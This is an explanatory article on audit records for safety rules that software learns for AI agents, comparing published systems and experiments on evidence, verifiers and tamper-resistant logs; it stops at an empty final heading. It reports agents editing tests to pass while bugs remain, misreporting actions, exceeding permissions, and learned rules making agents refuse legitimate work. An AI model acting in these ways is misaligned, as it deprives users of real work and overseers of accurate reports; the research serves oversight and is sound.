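# Audit records for learned agent safety rules: evidence, dates, verifiers and scope

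## What is a learned safety rule, and what is an audit record for one?

A learned safety rule is a restriction on an AI agent that software derives from logged behaviour or feedback, rather than one written by a person. An audit record is the information kept with the rule so that someone other than its maker can check where it came from, who or what tested it, and how the system has used it. Systems that learn rules this way are recent, most from 2026, and there appears to be no established standard for what the record should contain.

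An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment service. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop an agent runs in. At each step, the model receives the current state (the conversation, earlier tool outputs and the condition of the environment), picks a tool and its arguments, and gets back an observation that it uses in the next step. The risk comes from the tools. In the paper's example, an agent told to clean up temporary files may run a command that wipes the whole disk.

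A guardrail is a rule or check outside the model's weights that blocks, changes or advises on an agent's actions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. Because the agent might pay a different Bob, the guardrail has a trigger (a transfer is about to run), a check (the recipient is not a family member) and an enforcement (the agent pauses and asks the user to confirm).

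Experts have usually written such rules by hand. Ma and colleagues argue that handwritten rules become outdated because operators keep changing the models, tools and prompts while the rules stay fixed. Handwritten rules can also miss dangerous combinations of actions. Reading credentials is harmless and calling an outside service is routine, but doing one after the other may amount to data theft. These problems have led to interest in systems that revise their own rules.

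### How a system learns a rule

The hypothetical rule R-17 adapts an illustration from *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2027). A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. A test (a small program that checks whether the code behaves as intended) fails because of the bug. The agent edits the test until it passes and leaves the bug in place. The system around the agent later adopts R-17: "do not change a failing test, unless the task asks for a test correction". There are five steps between the edit and the active rule.

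The system first records the run in a log called a trace, which lists the instructions, tool calls, results and file changes in order. In AutoSpec, each event includes a timestamp, an event type, a snapshot of the state, the action and the tool's output. For R-17, the trace would include the developer's request, the failing test's output and the edit to the test file.

Next, someone or something has to identify a failure in the trace, which is hard because the test passes after the edit and the run looks like a success. In AutoSpec, users and reviewers label the whole trace safe or unsafe, because people often notice a bad outcome without knowing which action caused it. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) assumes only occasional reports from users, who may disagree with one another, blame the wrong thing or report a preference as a safety concern. Any mistake at this point carries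 over into the rule.

A proposer then drafts the rule. The proposer may be a language model, as in *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026). In AutoSpec, a logic-learning program does much of the drafting by searching for conditions that separate unsafe traces the current rules missed from safe traces they wrongly flagged. Drafting generalises from the original incident, so one edit to one test becomes a rule about failing tests everywhere, with an exception that the incident may never have exercised. *RIMRULE* (2026), a method for improving how agents use tools, drafts candidate rules from each failure separately and then prunes overlapping ones, so a surviving rule may stand in for several others.

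The fourth step, verification, varies widely between systems. VEPA's verifier, a deterministic program, confirms that every rule is well formed and that no two rules give opposite decisions on the same event. AutoSpec accepts a revision if it raises the rules' score on the labelled traces. In the experiments with a game-playing agent in *Phantom Guardrails* (2026), a judge scores the guards on recorded episodes and accepts or rejects each proposal. R-17 could pass VEPA's check just by being well formed and not contradicting an existing rule.

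The last step is activation, when the rule begins to affect the agent. A verified rule need not be activated immediately. VEPA keeps it inactive until enough evidence supports it. Among the labelled events that meet the rule's condition, VEPA counts those where the label agrees with the rule's decision (support, *s*) and those where it disagrees (contradiction, *c*). It then models the rule's error rate with the distribution Beta(α₀ + *c*, β₀ + *s*), where α₀ and β₀ express the starting assumption, and activates the rule only if a cautious upper estimate of that error rate is below a set limit.

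Suppose that α₀ and β₀ both equal 1, so that every error rate is equally likely at the start, and that the cautious estimate is the 95th percentile. (These settings are illustrative and do not come from the paper.) A rule with one supporting case and no contradictions then has an upper estimate of about 78 per cent for its error rate. With twenty supporting cases and no contradictions, the estimate falls to about 13 per cent. A rule like R-17, based on a single incident, could therefore pass verification the day it is drafted and have no effect on any agent for weeks. VEPA also withdraws a rule's authority when later feedback contradicts it, so a rule can go in and out of force without its wording changing.

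### Advice and enforcement

An active rule may work as advice or as enforcement. As advice, it is part of the text that the model reads and interprets before acting. With enforcement, code outside the model inspects a proposed action and can stop it. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) distinguishes the two in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the model interprets a "do not" in an instruction file, but a "deny" setting blocks the action before the agent can take it. Anthropic's guide recommends hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs at fixed points, because they make certain actions always happen without depending on the model's choice.

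Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared the written instructions in software projects with what coding agents then did, using 6,541 commits (saved sets of code changes) from 268 repositories. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but there was a sharp split between instructions they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. The rates for individual instructions are rough because half of the instructions had three or fewer commits to test them on. Some instructions, such as "Run the linter", are clear but leave no evidence in the finished files of whether the agent followed them.

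*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) reports a small comparison in which agents stayed within the run limits that the surrounding program enforced. When a limit of 30 iterations appeared only in the prompt, one phase ran to 67.

Enforcement is also limited, because code can act only on what it can detect. Yan examined 481 public instruction files and found that only about 4 to 16 per cent of the security rules retrieved from them had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. For example, a control can block the command that publishes a software package, but no built-in control can decide whether a line in a log contains a customer's secret.

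R-17 would probably have no matching control under Yan's criterion, which excludes any control that can apply a rule only by stopping many safe actions as well. A control could block every edit to test files, but it would also block the new tests that developers want. To apply the exception "unless the task asks for a test correction", the code would need information about what was requested. VEPA gets this kind of context by having a language model translate free text into fixed fields, then applying deterministic rules to those fields. Even an enforced rule may therefore depend on a model's interpretation of a request, so Nguyen and colleagues limit their guarantee to what happens after the translation.

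A rule's status can also change. *ContextCov* (2026) turns passive written instructions into executable checks, so code can start enforcing a rule that was only advice a month earlier. Anyone investigating an incident that occurred while R-17 was active therefore needs to know whether the rule was advice or enforced by code at the time. The agent may have disregarded the rule if it was advice, but if code enforced it, the check malfunctioned or did not cover the action.

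### The trace, the decision log and the audit record

Agent systems produce several kinds of record that are easy to confuse. One is the trace, which shows what an agent did in a single run. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of the field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes the trace as including instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations, messages between agents and final responses. A trace exists whether or not there is a rule.

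A decision log shows what the rules did. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against digitally signed mandates, logs every decision with the time, the call the agent proposed, the exact mandates and versions that applied, the outcome and the result of each condition checked. If R-17 ran under such a system, a reviewer could use the log to establish which version of the rule blocked a particular edit and when, but not why anyone wanted the rule.

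The audit record belongs to the rule itself. It traces rule R-17 back through its activation, check and draft to the run in which an agent weakened a test. A rule that is applied often might generate thousands of entries in the decision log and still have a single audit record.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) is the nearest published proposal, though it covers more than learned rules. It proposes that organisations keep a chronological, tamper-evident ledger over the whole life of a language-model system, from the choice of data to monitoring in use, so that they can reconstruct "what changed, when, and who authorized it". The ledger includes safety policies as versioned assets, with each change attributable to an actor and a time. An audit record for a learned rule applies the same idea to one rule, but it can be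 harder to record who authorized the rule. In the paper's scenarios, committees and clinical leaders give approval. A learned rule can go from failure to activation without any person approving it, so the only authorization to record may be the name of a program and the settings someone gave it.

The audit record must identify the traces that support a rule. The survey by Wang and colleagues separates what influenced an outcome from what supports it. For example, a tool's output can sway a decision without justifying it. Similarly, a proposer might read twenty traces while drafting R-17, only one of which shows a weakened test. All twenty influenced the draft, but a reviewer needs to know which one supports it.

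### What a reviewer cannot learn from R-17's wording

Suppose that a year later the agent refuses to correct a test that was wrong, and a reviewer traces the refusal to R-17. She has only the text of the rule, and she cannot tell from it whether software learned the rule or a colleague typed it, because people write very similar rules. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of instruction files, reports a ban on weakening tests to make them pass in 4.9 per cent of files, apparently counting only those that have rules on writing tests.

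She also cannot tell whether the failure ever occurred. *Phantom Guardrails* studies guards against failures that never happened. In one arm of the experiment, the proposer had to cite, for every guard, an episode containing an observed failure that the guard would remove. The judge looked up the episode and rejected any guard whose citation it could not confirm. R-17's wording contains no such citation and would be the same if the proposer had invented the incident.

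She could answer most of her questions with four fields. No standard prescribes them; they are inferred from what published systems keep and what researchers propose.

| Field | Question it answers | What the wording of R-17 leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | What happened that led to the rule? | Whether an agent really weakened a test, and whether that test was correct |
| Origin time | When did the rule arise, and when did it begin to affect the agent? | Whether the rule was in force during a given incident |
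| Verifier identifier | Who or what checked the rule, in which version, and against which test? | Whether the check went beyond the rule's grammar |
| Validity scope | For which systems, conditions and period does the rule hold? | Whether a lesson from one project's tests carries over to another's |

"Raw logs" here means the trace as the system first captured it, before anyone summarised or interpreted it. The verifier identifier must be exact enough for someone to trace the check and, where possible, repeat it. "Checked by a language model" is too vague, since a model's successor may give a different result for the same rule.

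These fields are useful only if the reviewer can trust that nobody has altered them, and hashes and digital signatures help with this. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change. A digital signature is a value computed from data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to confirm that the secret key's holder signed exactly those data. If the system stored a hash of R-17's trace in a safe place, the reviewer could detect a later edit to the trace. A signature on the verification result would tie it to the verifier's key. Neither tool can show that the trace was labelled correctly or that the check was done carefully.

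## What do existing rule-learning systems record?

Some rule-learning systems link each rule to the run that prompted it, while others store little more than the rule's wording. The five systems below are all designed to make agents perform better or more safely, and they mostly record what serves that purpose.

### Links from a rule to its evidence

R-17 is a simplified version of a rule in AgentGuard, which keeps more than the rule's wording. Dai and Wang start with traces of failed runs in which reviewers have already marked one abnormal action. From each trace, AgentGuard extracts a finding with five parts. For the agent that weakened a test, the finding looks like this:

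| Part of the finding | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | The user's instruction and the failed test |
| Action | The agent changed what the test checks |
| Outcome | The test is weaker and the bug remains |
| Support | The instruction, the test's output and the lines changed in the file |
| Stage | Project modification and validation |

The support entry is the most useful for a reviewer because it points to the trace itself rather than a description of it. AgentGuard uses a finding only if the trace shows the action, its outcome and the supporting evidence.

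AgentGuard then turns the finding into a rule, which also has five parts:

- **When:** the task requires a fix to the source code and a test exposes the bug.
- **DoNot:** change the test to get around the failure.
- **Unless:** the task explicitly requires a correction to the test.
- **Instead:** fix the code and rerun the test.
- **ApplyAt:** project modification and validation.

The finding shows how much broader the rule is than the incident. In Dai and Wang's example, the user had told the agent not to change the tests, but the rule also covers users who never mentioned tests. That may be sensible, but a reviewer who had only the rule would not know that the agent had originally disobeyed a direct instruction.

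AgentGuard merged 461 findings into 15 rules, an average of about 31 findings per rule. If two rules forbid the same action at the same stage and prescribe the same response, AgentGuard combines them and pools their evidence. A reviewer might therefore have dozens of traces to read for one rule. Dai and Wang do not describe a merge history, so she might not be able to tell which trace led to a particular exception.

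Each rule must also have supporting trace evidence, cover a situation the agent can recognise before acting, offer a clear alternative, and not interfere with legitimate work. Dai and Wang do not say who or what applies these criteria, whether AgentGuard stores the result, or whether it stores any dates.

The 15 rules were tested on 100 tasks kept out of the learning data. Each task contained one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without them. Three reviewers found abnormal actions in 69.0 per cent of runs without the rules and 26.7 per cent of runs with them. The share of fully successful runs rose from 21.7 per cent without the rules to 35.0 per cent with them. A run was fully successful if it handled the planted problem correctly, finished all the legitimate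 work and contained no abnormal action.

With AgentGuard's rules, the agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3 per cent of runs, compared with none without them. Every run used the same snapshot of a single repository, so the rules might do worse on other projects. The rules' text appeared in the traces, so the reviewers could tell which runs had used them, and this may have influenced their judgements. The rules are only advice, and in 33 of the 100 tasks the agent acted abnormally both with and without them.

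A reviewer could not tell from these results whether R-17 itself works. Dai and Wang sorted the rules into five groups and traced helpful and harmful effects only to each group, not to individual rules. The rule about tests shares a group with rules about source edits, refactoring, configuration and dependencies.

### Rules stored without their evidence

*AIR*, by Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), describes a system that writes a guardrail after each incident but stores much less about it. In one example, a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder and report on the system's configuration. The agent copies a sensitive system file into the project folder, where others might read it. An incident rule that a developer wrote in advance detects the copy. The agent then deletes the copy, checks that no other sensitive files remain exposed and ends the task.

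AIR then collects the agent's plan, the tool call, the state of the environment and the condition that identified the incident, and has the agent write a guardrail to prevent a repeat. The guardrail has only a name, a trigger (the tool that runs code), a condition to check and an instruction to block, with none of the incident's details. The only clue to its origin is its name, which adds "precheck" to the name of the incident rule.

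The missing details matter because the guardrail is broader than the incident. It blocks any plan to copy files "from system directories into user-level folders", whether or not the files are sensitive. If the guardrail later blocked a plan to copy a harmless file, a reviewer could not tell from the stored rule whether this was intended.

Xiao and colleagues ran the same tasks in three rounds to test whether the guardrails prevent repeated incidents. AIR could add or refine guardrails along the way. For a coding agent given 100 risky tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third, with a final set of nine guardrails. For an agent controlling a simulated household robot, they fell from 67 to 5 and then 2. Because the tasks were the same, the results are better evidence that the guardrails stop known incidents than that they stop new ones. The stored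 format has no version number or date, so someone reading one of the nine guardrails could not tell whether AIR had rewritten it between rounds, or why.

In a category of programming errors involving a missing default case, the agent caused 30 incidents and AIR detected 19 of them, yet Xiao and colleagues count 25 cases in which a guardrail prevented the incident from happening again. Guardrails written after some incidents may have covered others, but readers cannot check this without a record of which incident produced each guardrail.

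### Counts of supporting reports

LiSA, a system by Kim and colleagues, decides whether to allow or refuse an agent's action, and users report some of its mistakes. At the end of each day, a language model turns the new reports into at most three general policies. Each policy has a title, a description, a fuller text and a recommended decision. LiSA also stores the identifiers of the reports behind each policy and counts the cases that support it (*s*) or contradict it (*c*), as VEPA does.

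LiSA estimates a policy's accuracy from its counts of supporting cases (*s*) and contradictions (*c*), whereas VEPA estimates a rule's error rate. LiSA's score is the 5th percentile of Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*), and it uses the policy only if the score is at least 0.55. A policy with no contradictions needs five supporting cases to pass, which give it a score of about 0.61. One policy in the paper, which allows people in confidential roles to share public information, had 170 supporting cases and 2 contradictions, for a score of 0.964.

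Using the counts this way made LiSA more resistant to bad reports. When Kim and colleagues reversed 20 per cent of the reported labels, LiSA's F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.917 with the cautious estimate, 0.883 with the simple proportion of agreeing cases, and 0.854 when it used every policy it retrieved. The tests simulated several days of use with existing benchmark datasets, and Kim and colleagues note that reports in real use may be delayed or systematically wrong.

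The counts for a LiSA policy can include reports unrelated to its subject. LiSA treats all of a day's reports as one group and compares only their labels with a new policy's recommendation. Suppose users report eight mistakes in a day. LiSA should have allowed seven of the actions, which concern various subjects, and refused the eighth. Two of the reports concern sharing public information, so the language model writes a policy that allows it. The policy would start with seven supporting cases and one contradiction, enough to pass the threshold, and LiSA would list all eight reports as its source. The stored identifiers therefore show which reports the model was given, but not which ones justify the policy.

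When LiSA merges similar policies, it keeps the wording of the most typical one and adds up their counts. If two similar policies came from the same day, the total would include the same reports twice. LiSA also updates a policy's counts when new feedback arrives during use, but it carries those updates forward only if the next merger keeps the policy's exact wording. A policy's support could therefore fall after a merger even if no one had reported a mistake.

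The reports contain the case, LiSA's decision and the corrected label. This is less than a full trace, though it may be enough for a system that judges one action at a time. When groups of similar cases have opposite labels, LiSA also writes narrow local rules to distinguish them. In one example, it is acceptable to mention that a friend attended a public lecture, but not that he attended a meeting of a fringe group. The text of a local rule includes its counts, but LiSA uses the rule without applying the threshold.

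### Trace hashes and a "verified" mark

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a fuller written record. After each task, a language model reads the trace and the official feedback on the result. It can then edit five kinds of guidance for later tasks: the agent's general instructions, short lessons, step-by-step procedures, notes about permissions, and advice on interpreting warnings from a separate safety model. Each short lesson must have an identifier, its text, hashes of the supporting traces, a true-or-false "verified" mark and descriptive tags.

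The model must also explain each edit in a change record with 15 fields. These include the cause of the failure, the evidence for it, the future cases the edit should help, the harmless tasks it might disrupt, and an acceptance rule that describes the later feedback expected if the edit works. For R-17, the field on harmless tasks could list a developer correcting a faulty test. Cheng and colleagues do not describe a later step that compares results with the acceptance rule.

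The evidence is hard to trace from these fields. SafeCoEvo leaves out the names of tasks and datasets so that lessons apply more widely. Its template for a change record lists the evidence case as "current_episode", which identifies nothing once the agent has moved on to another task. A reviewer would have to rely on the hash, which could confirm that a trace is the right one only if someone had kept the trace and the reviewer could find it.

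The "verified" mark seems to mean that the failure happened, not that anyone has shown the lesson to prevent it. The model that writes the lesson also sets the mark, and it is instructed to add a lesson only when official feedback confirms a failure. The automatic check on the model's edits covers only their structure and does not rerun any task.

An example from the paper shows why a reviewer would still want the trace. A user reports power cuts in the northern part of a city and asks an agent to deal with them. The agent cannot tell which of three power grids the user means, but it sends a maintenance team to one anyway. The tool returns the message "Maintenance dispatched". A later status check shows that no team is on its way, yet the agent tells the user it has sent one. One of the resulting lessons is that future agents should not "fabricate the claim" when a check contradicts it. The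 agent was wrong to ignore the status check, but the tool had confirmed the dispatch, so someone who read only the lesson would wrongly think the agent had invented the claim.

The edited guidance had mixed effects. Over a stream of 1,024 tasks, unsafe outcomes fell from 28.4 per cent with fixed guidance to 18.0 per cent when SafeCoEvo could edit it. They fell from 20 per cent to zero on 200 new tasks involving attacks, but rose from 17 to 23 per cent on 100 new tasks testing general safety. A record of where each lesson had helped or harmed would be useful here, but it is not among the required fields for a lesson.

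SafeCoEvo also uses its accumulated experience to train the separate safety model. What that model learns is stored in its weights, without wording or an identifier, so there is no individual rule to attach a record to. A reviewer could still inspect the training examples, which include the proposed action, the model's verdict and the later feedback.

### Scores from a verifier

*MemGuard*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), comes closest to recording how a system checked what it learned. It stores general lessons from an agent's work, including warnings about past failures, so only some of its entries resemble safety rules. After each task, a language model acting as verifier scores the run on four criteria: whether the agent completed the task, the evidence is consistent, the actions were valid, and the experience would apply elsewhere.

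The verifier scores each criterion from 1 to 5, and MemGuard converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them. If the verifier gave three criteria a 4 and one a 3, the average would be about 0.69. (In practice, MemGuard uses the probability the verifier assigns to each possible score.) An ordinary lesson becomes active only if the average is at least 0.70 and a separate confidence measure is at least 0.60. When the result is uncertain, the verifier examines the run again, once focusing on the evidence and once on risks.

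MemGuard stores the result of the check with each lesson as four values: the average score, the confidence, a label (success, failure or uncertain) and the time of the check. It also records the lesson's status (provisional, active, a summary of other lessons, or archived), how often the agent has used it, and which other lessons conflict with it. Each lesson refers to specific observations or points of failure in the run.

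The stored values also affect which lessons the agent sees later and which ones MemGuard merges or archives. Wang and colleagues compared the full system with a version that used the verifier only to decide what to store. The full system did better in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Those benchmarks measure how well agents complete tasks, so the result does not show that the stored values make agents safer.

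The main weakness for an audit is that the verifier scores the run, not the lesson. MemGuard copies the run's score to every lesson drawn from it, so a sound lesson and a careless one from the same run would start with the same value. For a warning such as R-17, which comes from a run that went wrong, a low score would instead be supporting evidence, so MemGuard keeps warnings in a separate pool.

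The verifier could also miss the failure behind R-17. It receives the trace and the information visible to the agent, such as test results and error messages. If the verifier doesn't detect the edit that made the test pass, MemGuard might store the shortcut as a successful method, with a good score and a precise verification time.

### The records compared

The table compares the five systems on the four fields. "Present" means the stored record contains enough information to answer the field's question, and "partial" means it contains enough to answer some of it. "Absent" means the published format has no place for the information, and "not stated" means the paper's description is not enough to tell whether the system records it.

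| System | Raw logs | Origin time | Verifier identifier | Validity scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGuard, Dai and Wang | Present: links to parts of the trace | Not stated | Not stated | Partial: conditions, exceptions and stage of work |
| AIR, Xiao and colleagues | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial: tool and condition |
| LiSA, Kim and colleagues | Partial: identifiers of all reports in the day's group | Not stated | Partial: counts for and against, but no named verifier | Partial: conditions in the text, with local rules for disputed cases |
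| SafeCoEvo, Cheng and colleagues | Partial: hashes of traces | Absent | Partial: a true-or-false mark | Partial: tags, and possible harms in the change record |
| MemGuard, Wang and colleagues | Partial: references to observations in the run | Partial: time of verification | Partial: score, confidence and label, but no model name among the four values | Partial: current status and conflicting lessons |

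The five systems record evidence best and time worst. Four of them keep at least some way to trace a rule to its evidence. MemGuard records when the verifier checked a run, but a reviewer investigating an incident would also need to know when the lesson became active. Three systems store some result of a check, but none of the fields described above identifies the exact model or program that ran it.

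Every system records some conditions under which the agent should follow a rule, since it could not apply the rule otherwise. These conditions do not include the model, software version or project from which the system learned the rule. For example, Dai and Wang's results come from one version of Claude Code running one model, but none of the five parts of an AgentGuard rule records either.

These gaps probably exist because the systems mostly store what they use. LiSA uses its counts to decide whether to apply a policy, and MemGuard uses its scores to choose between lessons. Storing an activation date or a verifier's version number would not improve an agent's benchmark results, so researchers trying to raise those results have little reason to store either.

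A field in a published format does not show that anyone has used it for an audit. The evaluations described here measure what agents do, such as how often they act unsafely or finish a task. They do not test whether a person can start with a rule and find the events behind it. For example, AgentGuard's agent receives a rule's conditions, exceptions and safe alternative, but not the links to its evidence. If every link led to the wrong trace, the agent would behave the same way, and the rate of abnormal runs would still be 26.7 per cent.

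## Why keep the raw logs and not only a summary of the failure?

A summary is quicker to read than a log, but it may describe a failure that never happened. In *Phantom Guardrails*, language models proposed guards against rule violations they had made up, and gave plausible reasons for the guards. A reviewer who had only those reasons would have had little cause to doubt them, but with the logs she could have seen that they were false.

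### A guard against a move that never occurred

The experiment uses a simple game on a four-by-four board. Each game in the log has four moves, each tagged as legal or illegal. A proposer reads a set of games and decides which of four guards to switch on. One repairs badly written moves, one adds notes to the agent's view of the board, one blocks moves off the board, and one blocks a "special-rule violation".

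The special-rule guard stops only illegal attempts at castling, the chess move that shifts the king and a rook together. The program that generates the games cannot produce a castling move, so this guard has nothing to block unless the researchers insert one by hand. They could therefore judge every proposal exactly, using a short program that searches the games for an illegal castling move. If it finds none, the guard is unwarranted.

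Five models each made 12 proposals for each of three sets of games, which gives 60 runs per set:

| Games the proposer saw | Runs in which it switched on the special-rule guard |
|---|---|
| Some illegal castling moves | 60 of 60 |
| Legal moves only, with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Legal moves only, with a square repeated in some games | 15 of 60 |

The game has no rule against repeating a square, yet the models switched on the guard in a quarter of the runs with that pattern. One model, glm-5.1, cited a game in which the agent had played square B2 three times. It wrote that such repeats broke "the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice".

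The agent did play B2 three times in the game the model named. That explanation's only mistake is the claim that this broke a rule, and a reviewer could find it only by looking at the log, where all three moves are tagged "legal". If the audit record held only the explanation, it would preserve the mistake along with convincing details.

### When the models invented a failure

When a model made a single proposal, it invented a failure only if three conditions were met. One was that the pattern resembled a rule from familiar board games, such as a ban on playing an occupied square. When four of twelve games contained planted repeated squares, the models switched on the guard in 13 of 60 runs. They never did so in 180 runs with other patterns, such as moves along a diagonal.

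For models to switch on the special-rule guard, the prompt also had to leave open whether the game had further rules. A short note saying that the tags were complete and there were no hidden rules reduced the count from 15 to zero. The count also fell to zero when the instructions called the games "logged games" instead of "failing games" and asked for whatever guards the games warranted.

Systems that learn safety rules may often meet the conditions about the prompt, because they are meant to fix failures and nobody can give them a complete list of what counts as unsafe. For example, a proposer for R-17 might report a violation when an agent edits a test, based on programmers' disapproval of weakening tests, even though the test was wrong and the user wanted it corrected.

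The 25 per cent rate does not apply to language models in general, because one model, glm-5.1, produced 11 of the 15 invented failures, though it made only 12 proposals on those games. Two other models produced the remaining four, and another two produced none. The experiment also used one artificial game and a fixed menu of guards, so nobody knows how often proposers invent failures when they read the logs of working agents.

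### Why counting failures does not expose the guard

Testing an unwarranted rule may not lead a system to discard it, because many tests measure only whether failures have stopped. In the experiment, the score was the share of games without a failure once the guards had run. On twelve legal games, the score was 12 out of 12 with or without the special-rule guard, so the test gave no reason to remove it.

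The researchers also ran a version with four rounds of proposals, in which accepted guards stayed in place. When the judge accepted any guard that did not lower the score, the special-rule guard was present in 1 of 60 runs after the first round and 11 after the fourth, even though the instructions no longer described the games as failing. When a stricter judge required the score to rise, the guard still entered in 2 of 60 runs because the models had proposed it together with useful guards.

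The judge kept the guard out of all 60 runs when it required a citation and looked up the cited game in the log. In one rejected citation, the model deepseek-v4-pro justified the special-rule guard with a game that did contain a failure, but the failure was a badly written move, which a different guard repairs. The citation would have looked sound if the record had given only the game's number.

In a related test, the researchers gave models a ledger of how much each guard had helped. When the ledger was accurate, the models removed useless guards 94 per cent of the time. When it wrongly listed a useful guard as worthless, they removed that guard 96 per cent of the time. A reviewer who relies on a summary could make the same mistake and would need the raw logs to notice it.

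### What accurate summaries leave out

Even a truthful summary may omit the event that a reviewer later needs. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with their tool-call logs in a collection of 5,851 sessions with real developers. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a model that read only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log. Reports were just as sparse for sessions that later needed human correction.

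A summary omits details, and its writer has to guess which ones will matter. An agent that weakened the test behind R-17 could truthfully report that all tests now pass, without mentioning the change. Reports can also be false. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), some agents denied having run planted code although independent logs had recorded it.

People still need to see the log when another model checks the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model compare agents' claims with the logged actions, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model judged 66 claims to be supported, but the human reader accepted only 36. The researchers could detect this disagreement only because they had kept the logs, and they decided to draw no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

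Raw logs also seem to help systems that learn from them. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the program around a language model that classifies texts. The median accuracy was 34.6 per cent when the agent saw earlier programs and their scores, and 34.9 per cent when it also saw written summaries of the runs. With the full logs, it was 50.0 per cent. The experiment tested program improvement rather than auditing, but both require working out why a run went wrong.

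### What evidence to keep

The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that, unlike conventional software logs, agents' logs need to cover exchanges with the model, tool use and messages between agents. The list below combines what researchers record with what a reviewer of R-17 would need.

| Evidence | What the reviewer could check for R-17 |
|---|---|
| Instructions and other text given to the model | Whether the user had asked for a correction to the test |
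| Tool calls with their arguments | Which file the agent edited, and how |
| Tool results, including errors | Whether the test failed before the edit and passed after it |
| State before and after the run | Whether the bug was still in the code |
| Model and configuration, including tools and active rules | Whether the failure might be specific to one set-up |
| Similar runs that did not fail | Whether agents also edit failing tests for good reasons |

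The text given to the model is easy to overlook because many logs keep only what an agent wrote or did. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, asked an AI agent to find the decisive mistake in 220 failed runs. It found the exact step in 30 per cent of runs when it had the full log, but in only 17 per cent when the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system. The low score with the full log also shows that finding the cause of a failure remains difficult even when raw logs make it possible.

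A log without its contents can be enough to detect a failure but not to find its cause. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) created runs in which an agent should update one record but an early step selects another. Every later step then works correctly on the wrong record. When five language models saw only metadata, such as event types and statuses, they could tell almost perfectly which runs had failed, but they identified the step that caused the failure in at most 0.5 per cent of cases. With the full log, they identified it in 34 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers hid only the content of the early decision, no model identified the step in any case.

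Reviewers also need logs of successful runs for comparison. Suppose agents edited a test in all five runs that reviewers labelled as failures, but also in 95 of 100 successful runs. The edits are then weak evidence for R-17, although they would seem strong if reviewers saw only the failures. A random sample of successful runs is enough, together with any that the proposer read.

A log can also be incomplete even if no one has edited it. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports that when an agent built with Anthropic's software kit delegated work to sub-agents, the main trace did not include the sub-agents' tool calls. If a sub-agent had weakened the test, the main trace might show only that the parent agent delegated the bug fix. The record should therefore link to the sub-agents' logs or state that they are missing.

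### Evidence that the agent cannot change

An agent that can write to its own log could alter the evidence, deliberately or by accident. HarnessAudit, a testing framework by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), avoids this by collecting evidence through channels the agents don't control. Its 210 tasks cover areas such as finance, healthcare and software engineering, and most use simulated services.

Before each run, HarnessAudit prepares rules about which tools and data each agent may use, and hides these rules from the agents. During the run, the surrounding software records every tool call, data access, message and change of state. It also takes snapshots of the environment before and after. Only after the run ends does HarnessAudit score it, by comparing the recorded actions with the hidden rules.

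Raw logs can show violations that the final answer hides. For example, an agent might refund the right order after opening another customer's records. With the same surrounding software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on completing tasks (0.74 against 0.56, where 1 is perfect), but much lower on staying within its permissions (0.34 against 0.77). Someone who saw only the completed work would have thought Claude Opus 4.6 was the better choice.

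HarnessAudit adds events to the trace without overwriting earlier ones and keeps the final database or project files. Researchers can therefore judge an old run again without repeating it. If people later disagreed about what counts as weakening a test under R-17, a reviewer could apply a new definition to the saved files, even if the model that edited them was no longer available.

It may be harder to keep the evidence separate from the agent in everyday use. HarnessAudit gets its Claude Code traces from session files that Claude Code saves. If those files are on a developer's computer and the agent can run shell commands there, it may be able to change them. It would be safer to send each event, as it happens, to storage the agent has no permission to write to. Even then, the log might show that the agent started a script without showing everything the script did, which is another reason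 to save the state before and after.

### Storing the log or a link to it

An audit record can contain a copy of the log or just refer to it. AgentGuard's links take the second approach, and SafeCoEvo stores a hash. The choice affects what a reviewer can do later:

| What the record contains | What the reviewer can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the log | Read the evidence immediately | Each copy may contain secrets and takes up space |
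| A hash and a pointer to the log | Find the log and confirm that it matches | The pointer fails if someone moves or deletes the log |
| A hash alone | Confirm that a log she already has is the right one | She may never find the log |
| An explanation alone | Learn what the proposer claimed | She cannot test the claim |

A hash and a pointer are usually better when many rules share the same traces and someone is responsible for keeping the logs. The hash must cover the log as the system first captured it. If it is computed after a model has cleaned up or shortened the log, a match confirms only that nobody has changed the edited version.

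A hash can sometimes replace the log. *Phantom Guardrails* gives a hash for each set of games, so anyone with the code can regenerate the games and confirm that they match exactly. This works because a program with fixed settings produced the games. A working agent's run usually cannot be regenerated, because the model may respond differently and the websites or files it used may have changed.

### Secrets and personal data

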